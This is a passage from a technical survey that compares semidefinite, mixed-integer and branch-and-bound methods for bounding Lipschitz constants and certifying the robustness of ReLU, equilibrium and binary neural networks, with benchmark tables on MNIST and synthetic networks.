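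A fourth reviewer defended the paper, arguing that smaller networks are acceptable because verifying a network is much harder than training one. The reviewer also argued that testing the applications separately would not add much, since they depend on the tightness of the bound. The synthetic experiment supports this second point, since a smaller constant led directly to more certificates.

The published version contains certification experiments on the synthetic task and MNIST, and its appendix covers networks with two hidden layers. It also claims less than the preprint. The preprint's abstract said the method "not only runs faster" than linear programming but also gives sharper bounds, while the published abstract describes a trade-off, with better bounds in less time in some cases. The reviews may not have caused this change, because one already describes the results as a trade-off. A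 reviewer had also objected to the claim that most deep learning applications concern the L-infinity norm, and the published paper limits this claim to certification.

The area chair asked for a time estimate on standard image networks such as AlexNet or ResNet. The paper doesn't give one, and the current method could not run on them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a usual input size for such networks, has 150,528 values. HR-2 needs two variables for each value, so its first-order matrix would have more than 300,000 rows even without the hidden units. About 10,000 rows are already too many for SDP solvers.

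### LipSDP and its successors

The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) divides the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants into bound propagation, spectral alignment, convex relaxation and relaxed integer programming. HR-2 and LipSDP are both convex relaxations. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019, and it has become the usual reference point for the L2 norm.

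LipSDP compares two inputs to the network. If the input to a ReLU changes by Δ between them, its output changes by some δ between 0 and Δ, so δ(δ − Δ) ≤ 0. LipSDP multiplies the inequality for each unit by a non-negative weight, adds them up, and uses an SDP to look for weights for which the sum implies a bound on the change in the network's output.

LipSDP doesn't use the biases, because they cancel when one input is subtracted from the other. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that this can make the bound loose. They construct networks with d hidden units whose true Lipschitz constant ranges from 0 to a multiple of d when only the biases change. A method that ignores biases must give all these networks the same bound, which has to be valid for the one with the largest constant.

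The two-unit network from earlier, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), is a small case of this. Its constant is 1. With biases of +1 instead of −1, both units are active between −1 and 1, and the slope there is 2. LipSDP can't tell the two networks apart, so its bound is at least 2 for both. HR-2 does use the biases, and its bound for inputs up to 2 is 1.6. (With a single input, the L2 and L-infinity norms are the same.)

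Most of the later work on LipSDP aims to reduce its computation. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) use a version of it during training and find that the time for the SDP step grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons makes this step take eight times as long. To train on larger image datasets, including ImageNet, they replace the joint condition with a separate one for each layer. The best value of each layer's condition is that layer's squared norm, so this split alone gives the old product of norms. Training can reduce that product, but this isn't possible when certifying a finished network.

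ECLipsE, from 2024, keeps some of the interaction between layers. It solves one small problem per layer and passes on a matrix that summarizes the layers before it, so the computation grows linearly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend it to local Lipschitz constants in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. Their method first bounds the values each unit can receive within the input region. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the region has a known slope, which makes the bound computed in the next step tighter. They test small networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, and report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional SDP methods.

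Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE on a three-layer MNIST network of width 100. It gave an L2 bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, compared with 26.78 for the product of the layers' norms. They then tried a much simpler method, which rescales the weights to reduce that product. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the product of norms but not the network's function. Searching for the best rescaling lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, achieving more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

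In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) tested LipSDP on untrained networks with a limit of 60 seconds per run. It worked on networks with up to nine hidden layers of 64 units, or 576 neurons. They estimate that the best implementations can handle shallow networks with hundreds of neurons per layer, still far fewer than many networks in practical use have. Their own sampling method reached 704 neurons, but it gives a lower bound and so can't certify anything.

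### Exact methods

Some methods compute the constant exactly, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, uses mixed-integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns record which ReLUs are on. LipMIP covers the L1 and L-infinity norms. In the 60-second test by Nazarov and colleagues, it handled networks with up to three hidden layers, or 192 neurons.

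LipBaB uses branch and bound. It picks a unit that could be either on or off, splits the input region into the two cases, and computes an upper bound for each. If the upper bound for one part is below a known lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the algorithm discards that part. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear on that part, so its constant there is a matrix norm. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method from ReLU networks to all piecewise linear networks.

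The networks in these tests are tiny. In the L2 norm, the algorithm took 21 seconds on a ReLU network with 9 inputs and two layers of 16 units. It took almost eleven hours (39,283 seconds) on one with 13 inputs and layers of 20, 16 and 8 units, and had not finished after twelve hours on another with 11 inputs and two layers of 24. The algorithm can stop early and still return valid upper and lower bounds. It also runs much faster when the inputs are restricted to a smaller region. On a network with 11 inputs and two layers of 24 units but a different activation function, restricting each input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time from about six minutes to five seconds.

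Exact values are also useful for checking other methods. In two of Splittgerber's tests, LipSDP's supposedly most accurate variant returned less than the true constant, giving 1.30 instead of 1.74 and 5,895 instead of 10,802. An invalid upper bound like this could certify a network that isn't robust. ul Abdeen and colleagues avoid this variant because earlier work had found counterexamples to it. The restricted "neuron" variant gave 1.84 in the first test, a valid bound 6% above the exact value.

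### Rivals in the L-infinity norm

Most of the LipSDP family works in the L2 norm, so HR-2's closest competitors are LiPopt, LipMIP and the local bounds that Shi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by bound propagation, which passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. Kuang and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes uninformative over large regions, while a local constant is easy to compute accurately over small enough ones. HR-2 might therefore be most useful for regions in between, or for large boxes like those in the 2020 certification tests, but nobody seems to have tested this.

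Direct verifiers do not use the Lipschitz constant. Given an image and a value of ε, they try to prove that no other label can score higher than the predicted one. By 2020 there were versions based on SDPs, linear programs and mixed-integer programs. Raghunathan and colleagues had posed the task as a quadratic optimization problem in 2018, so Latorre Gomez's claim in *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) to the first certification algorithm based on polynomial optimization holds at most for methods that use Lipschitz constants. A direct verifier can use the details of each image but must be rerun for each one, whereas the 45 constants for the digit network apply to every image and every ε that fits in the box. The 2020 paper does not test its method against a direct verifier.

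In newer work, Xu and Sivaranjani compare their method with LipSDP, LipDiff, GeoLip and several others, all in the L2 norm, but not with HR-2. Splittgerber doesn't test HR-2 either, nor do Nazarov and colleagues. The only published comparisons of HR-2 with rival methods appear to be the Toulouse group's own from 2020, which Magron and Wang repeated in their 2022 book.

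## Later studies: finer relaxations, other networks and a test of exactness

HR-2 tightened Shor's relaxation by adding second-order conditions on pairs of variables. Using larger groups of variables would tighten it further and still take far less computation than the full second-order relaxation. In *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (2021), Chen, Lasserre and colleagues turned this idea into a general method and measured how much the extra conditions help.

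### Second-order conditions on chosen subsets

The method has two settings for each constraint. The *level* is the number of variables in a subset, and the *depth* is the number of subsets. Each subset gets its own second-order moment matrix and a second-order version of the constraint. Level 0 adds nothing to Shor's relaxation. At the highest level, one subset contains all the variables, which gives the full second-order relaxation. HR-2 uses level 2 and depth 1 for the constraints with few variables, and level 0 for the dense ones.

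A subset of l variables needs a matrix with (l+2 choose 2) rows, which is 15 at level 4 and 45 at level 8. The Lipschitz problem for a network with 40 inputs and 40 hidden units has 120 variables, so its full second-order matrix has 7,381 rows. The subsets are hard to choose, because there are about 840 billion ways to pick 8 variables out of 120, and Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds the best ones. They compared eight selection rules on two instances of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Random selection came first in four of eight comparisons, including one tie. For neural networks, they took the variables in order.

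They tested the method at depth 1 on random networks with one hidden layer and as many hidden units as inputs. Besides bounding Lipschitz constants, they tried direct certification, which bounds the score gap itself.

| Problem | Units per layer | Lower bound | Shor | Level 4 | Level 8 | Time, Shor | Time, level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, ε = 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.1 s | 26 s |
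| Lipschitz, ε = 10 | 40 | 7.40 | 9.07 | 8.97 | 8.78 | 33 s | 334 s |
| Lipschitz, ε = 0.1 | 40 | 5.02 | 7.30 | 7.21 | 7.07 | 144 s | 254 s |
| Score gap, ε = 10 | 50 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 72.10 | 69.92 | 82 s | 333 s |
| Score gap, ε = 0.1 | 50 | 0.614 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 106 s | 206 s |

On the smallest networks, the level 8 upper bound matches the lower bound. With 40 units, it is only about 3% below Shor's bound, for both global and local Lipschitz constants. Chen and colleagues conclude that local constants are harder to estimate, because the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is up to 41% for local constants and 19% for global ones. The upper bounds may be closer than this to the true constants, since the lower bounds could be too low.

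The gains in direct certification are smaller still. A certificate requires the true maximum to be negative, and at ε = 0.1 this was possible for only one of the ten networks. Shor's relaxation already gave a negative bound for that network, −0.025, so the extra conditions lowered the bound to −0.031 at level 8 but certified no additional networks.

The same method works much better on sparse problems. On one Max-Cut graph with 800 nodes, level 6 lowered Shor's bound from 629.2 to 564.6, close to the best known cut of 564. Each node in that graph has few neighbours, so a small subset of variables can contain most of those that interact with a given variable, whereas in a fully connected network every hidden unit depends on every input. Chen and colleagues call adapting the method to large real networks "a big challenge".

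### Networks defined by an equation

The group next tried a kind of network with fewer variables. In an equilibrium network, the hidden layer feeds back into itself, and its output z is the solution of

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u),

where x is the input. The scores are Cz + c, as in an ordinary network. Such an equation can have several solutions. With a single unit, for example, z = ReLU(2z − 1) holds for both z = 0 and z = 1. Monotone equilibrium networks, or monDEQs, which Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter introduced in 2020, avoid this by restricting W during training. For some m > 0, every vector v must satisfy vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖₂². With one unit this means that the feedback weight is at most 1 − m. The equation then has exactly one solution.

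The polynomial encoding of ReLU applies directly to this equation. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) used this encoding to build three SDP models. They tested them on a monDEQ trained on MNIST, with 784 inputs and 87 hidden units.

The robustness model applies Shor's relaxation to the score gap between a rival label and the predicted one, over all inputs within ε of the image. It requires solving up to nine SDPs per image, each taking about 150 seconds. The ellipsoid model computes a small ellipsoid that contains every output the network can produce from these inputs, then checks whether a rival label has the highest score anywhere in the ellipsoid. This takes about 500 seconds per image.

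The Lipschitz model bounds one constant over a ball large enough to contain all the test images. It has to differentiate an equation, and the matrix J of partial derivatives of z satisfies an equation of its own,

J = diag(s)(WJ + U),

where s contains the slopes of the ReLUs. J has 87 × 784 = 68,208 entries, too many for an SDP solver. Chen and colleagues therefore track only the product of J with a single vector, which takes two new vectors of 87 unknowns. The resulting SDP still has a matrix of 1,937 rows, compared with 872 for the robustness model. It took 1,757 seconds in the L2 norm and 1,899 in the L-infinity norm, but it only has to run once per norm.

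The table gives the percentage of the first 100 test images that each model certified. It also includes an earlier Lipschitz bound by Chirag Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, which requires no optimization. The last column shows how often a standard attack, projected gradient descent, failed to change the label. No certificate can exist for an image on which the attack succeeds.

| Norm and ε | Robustness | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz | Earlier Lipschitz bound | Attack failed |
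|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| L-infinity, 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 24% | 0% | 99% |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The network misclassifies one of the 100 images, so no method could certify more than 99% of them. In the L-infinity norm, the robustness model certifies 24% of the images at ε = 0.05, while the Lipschitz model certifies 24% only at ε = 0.01.

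One Lipschitz constant can serve every image because it limits the slope everywhere in the large ball. It certifies fewer images for the same reason, since the steepest point may be far from the image being tested. The Lipschitz model also bounds the two scores separately, which is a looser test and requires the top score to lead by more than 2εL. The training code divides pixel values by 0.3081, so an ε of 0.01 becomes 0.0325 at the network's input. With L = 108.84, the lead must exceed about 7.1. The robustness model covers only inputs near the image and treats the two scores together.

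Chen and colleagues' comparison makes the earlier bound look worse than it is. They convert it to the L-infinity norm factor by factor and get about 824. But the same earlier method gives 4.80 for the whole network in the L2 norm, and multiplying this by the usual factor of 28 gives a valid L-infinity bound of about 134. This would reduce the required lead from 53 to 8.7. The SDP bound of 108.84 is still better, but by a factor of 1.2 instead of 7.6.

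The Lipschitz model is faster for more than a couple of images. Certifying all 10,000 MNIST test images with the robustness model would take up to 156 days, at 1,350 seconds each. The Lipschitz model would take about half an hour, plus a quick check for each image.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that monDEQs, unlike ordinary networks, are much less robust to L-infinity perturbations than to L2 ones. Some of this difference is automatic, because the L-infinity region is larger at the same ε. Some evidence does support the contrast with ordinary networks. At an L-infinity ε of 0.1, the attack succeeded on 85% of the images for the monDEQ, whereas HR-2 had certified 67% on the 2020 digit network. But that network came from Raghunathan and colleagues' work on certified defences, so it isn't a typical ordinary network.

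### When a bound is exact

None of these models shows how far its bound is from the true value. Magron and two colleagues at LAAS, Dimitri Peaucelle and Sophie Tarbouriech, worked on this problem with Yoshio Ebihara and Xin Dai of Kyushu University. Their 2023 paper, *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, gives a test that can prove that a computed bound is exact.

They use "local Lipschitz constant" for the largest change in the output, in the L2 norm, when the input moves by at most ε from a given point. This is a distance, whereas the usual local Lipschitz constant is a ratio. Dividing the distance by ε gives a lower bound on that ratio, because another pair of points in the region may have a steeper slope between them. The maximum output change is more useful for certifying the one image at the centre.

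Their upper bound uses *multipliers*, a tool from control theory. If q is the input of a ReLU and p its output, then p and p − q are both non-negative and their product is zero. The vector v contains the number 1 and all the values of p − q and p, so it has no negative entries. A matrix Q is *copositive* if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries, so any copositive Q gives vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every actual network input. The SDP searches for a Q that, combined with the limit on the input change, proves the smallest possible bound on the output change.

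Testing whether a matrix is copositive is a hard problem, so Ebihara and colleagues use only matrices whose entries are all non-negative, which are always copositive. These matrices include the multipliers in an earlier SDP method by Fazlyab and colleagues as a special case, so the new bound is never worse for the same network. In terms of polynomial optimization, the method adds products of pairs of constraints to Shor's relaxation.

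The exactness test uses the dual of this SDP, whose solution is a moment matrix H with rows for 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs. An actual input gives a matrix of rank one, the vector of these values times its own transpose. Ebihara and colleagues prove that, conversely, if the optimal H has rank one, its first row contains an actual input within ε of the original, together with the correct ReLU outputs, and the output change there equals the bound. The bound is then exact, and the input is a worst case. Running the network on this input can confirm that the change is as large as stated.

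The test is inconclusive when the solution's rank is above one, because the relaxation may still be exact. In the unit disk example, the relaxation was exact, but its solution could be the average of two minimizers, which has rank two. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) examines when second-order relaxations can be guaranteed in advance to be exact.

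Ebihara and colleagues applied their test to the digit network from the 2020 experiments. With all 500 ReLUs the SDP was too large, so they first eliminated those that cannot switch between zero and positive output within an L2 distance ε of the image. In this region, the input of a ReLU varies by at most ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. A ReLU whose input stays positive passes it unchanged and can be replaced by a linear term, while one whose input stays negative always outputs zero and can be removed. At ε = 0.1 this left 26 ReLUs. The smaller network gives the same outputs as the original throughout the region, so a worst case for it is also a worst case for the original.

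They chose one image of a 2. After 2,289 seconds, the solver returned a bound of 0.1416 and a matrix of numerical rank one. The input extracted from the matrix changed the output by 0.1416, which confirmed that the bound was exact. The scores of the winner and its closest rival were 0.7448 and 0.5347. A change in the output can alter the difference between two scores by at most √2 times its length, so the label is safe if the change stays below

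(0.7448 − 0.5347)/√2 = 0.1485.

The bound is 5% below this threshold, so no perturbation of L2 size up to 0.1 can change the label.

This result is strong, but it covers a very small region. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, an L2 perturbation of 0.1 changes each pixel by less than 0.004. A larger ε would leave more ReLUs in the network and make the SDP harder to solve. This image is the paper's only MNIST example. The paper leaves the L-infinity norm and a comparison with HR-2 to future work.

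### Networks without a Lipschitz constant

A binary neural network replaces ReLU with the sign function, so each hidden unit outputs −1 or 1, and its weights are −1, 0 or 1. This saves memory and computation on small devices. The sign function also rules out Lipschitz bounds, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can flip a unit and make a score jump. Lasserre and Magron, with colleagues in Singapore, therefore verified these networks directly in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025), by looking for a positive lower bound on the predicted label's score lead over each other label.

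The conditions a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0 encode the sign function a = sign(b). Shor's relaxation of this encoding is weak. Yang and colleagues prove that, for every binary network with at least two hidden layers, linear programming gives a better bound for some linear objective. The second-order relaxation is always at least as good as linear programming, but it is too large to solve.

Their solution is to add constraints that are redundant in the original problem but useful in its relaxation. They replace ab ≥ 0 with

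(a + 1)b ≥ 0 and (a − 1)b ≥ 0,

which they adapt from the 2020 encoding of the ReLU derivative. Adding the two gives back 2ab ≥ 0. They also use the fact that the weighted sum entering a unit can't exceed the sum N of the absolute values of its weights. If s is the weighted sum before the bias, then (a + 1)(N − s) ≥ 0 and (1 − a)(N + s) ≥ 0 hold for every real input. With these constraints, the first-order bound is never worse than the linear programming bound.

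They compared the method with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, on the first 100 MNIST test images, giving Gurobi 600 seconds per problem. Unlike the SDP, Gurobi can also prove that an image is not robust. The table shows the results for a network with two hidden layers of 500 units and about a third of its weights equal to zero. The L-infinity sizes are in grey levels out of 255, and the L2 sizes are on the paper's own scale.

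| Norm and size | Linear program: robust | SDP: robust | SDP: mean time | Gurobi: robust | Gurobi: not robust | Gurobi: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 3.6 s | 95 | 3 | 0.04 s |
| L-infinity, 1 | 1 | 21 | 10.8 s | 50 | 15 | 252 s |
| L-infinity, 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 38.3 s | 12 | 20 | 428 s |
| L2, 10 | – | 70 | 5.2 s | 93 | 3 | 33 s |
| L2, 20 | – | 36 | 19.5 s | 30 | 4 | 447 s |
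| L2, 30 | – | 13 | 34.2 s | 6 | 4 | 556 s |

In the L-infinity norm, Gurobi certifies more images in every test, including those on a second network with fewer zero weights. For large L2 perturbations, the SDP certifies more images in much less time. Yang and colleagues report average speedups for the SDP of 4.5 times in the L-infinity norm and 11.4 times in the L2 norm, but these averages include images on which the SDP finished quickly without an answer. On the 21 images the SDP certified at an L-infinity perturbation size of 1, Gurobi was faster, averaging 1.4 seconds against 8.2. At a size of 1.5, the SDP was about seven times as fast on the images it certified.

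All these L-infinity perturbations are small. A change of 1.5 grey levels is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the 2020 tests used perturbations of up to 0.1. Yang and colleagues suggest using their SDP inside an exact solver in place of its linear programs, but have not built such a solver.

The SDP is also more reliable numerically. If the input of a unit is −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, a rounding error can flip its sign and invalidate Gurobi's answer, so Yang and colleagues had to give Gurobi a safety margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero. They point out that, for the SDP, interval arithmetic can enclose the solver's errors and produce a rigorous bound. This would provide the numerical check missing from the 2020 method.

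Direct verification still needs a separate SDP for each rival label, which means nine for digits but 999 for a dataset with a thousand labels. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), a group in Paris, replace these with a single problem. They give each rival a variable that is 0 or 1, require these variables to add up to 1, and subtract the selected rival's score from that of the correct label. Minimizing the difference selects the rival with the highest score relative to the correct label. They prove that the optimum of this exact problem equals the smallest of the separate optima. Its relaxation may be looser, so they add inequalities to tighten it. Like Ebihara and colleagues, they also remove ReLUs that cannot switch, but they do so in networks with several hidden layers.
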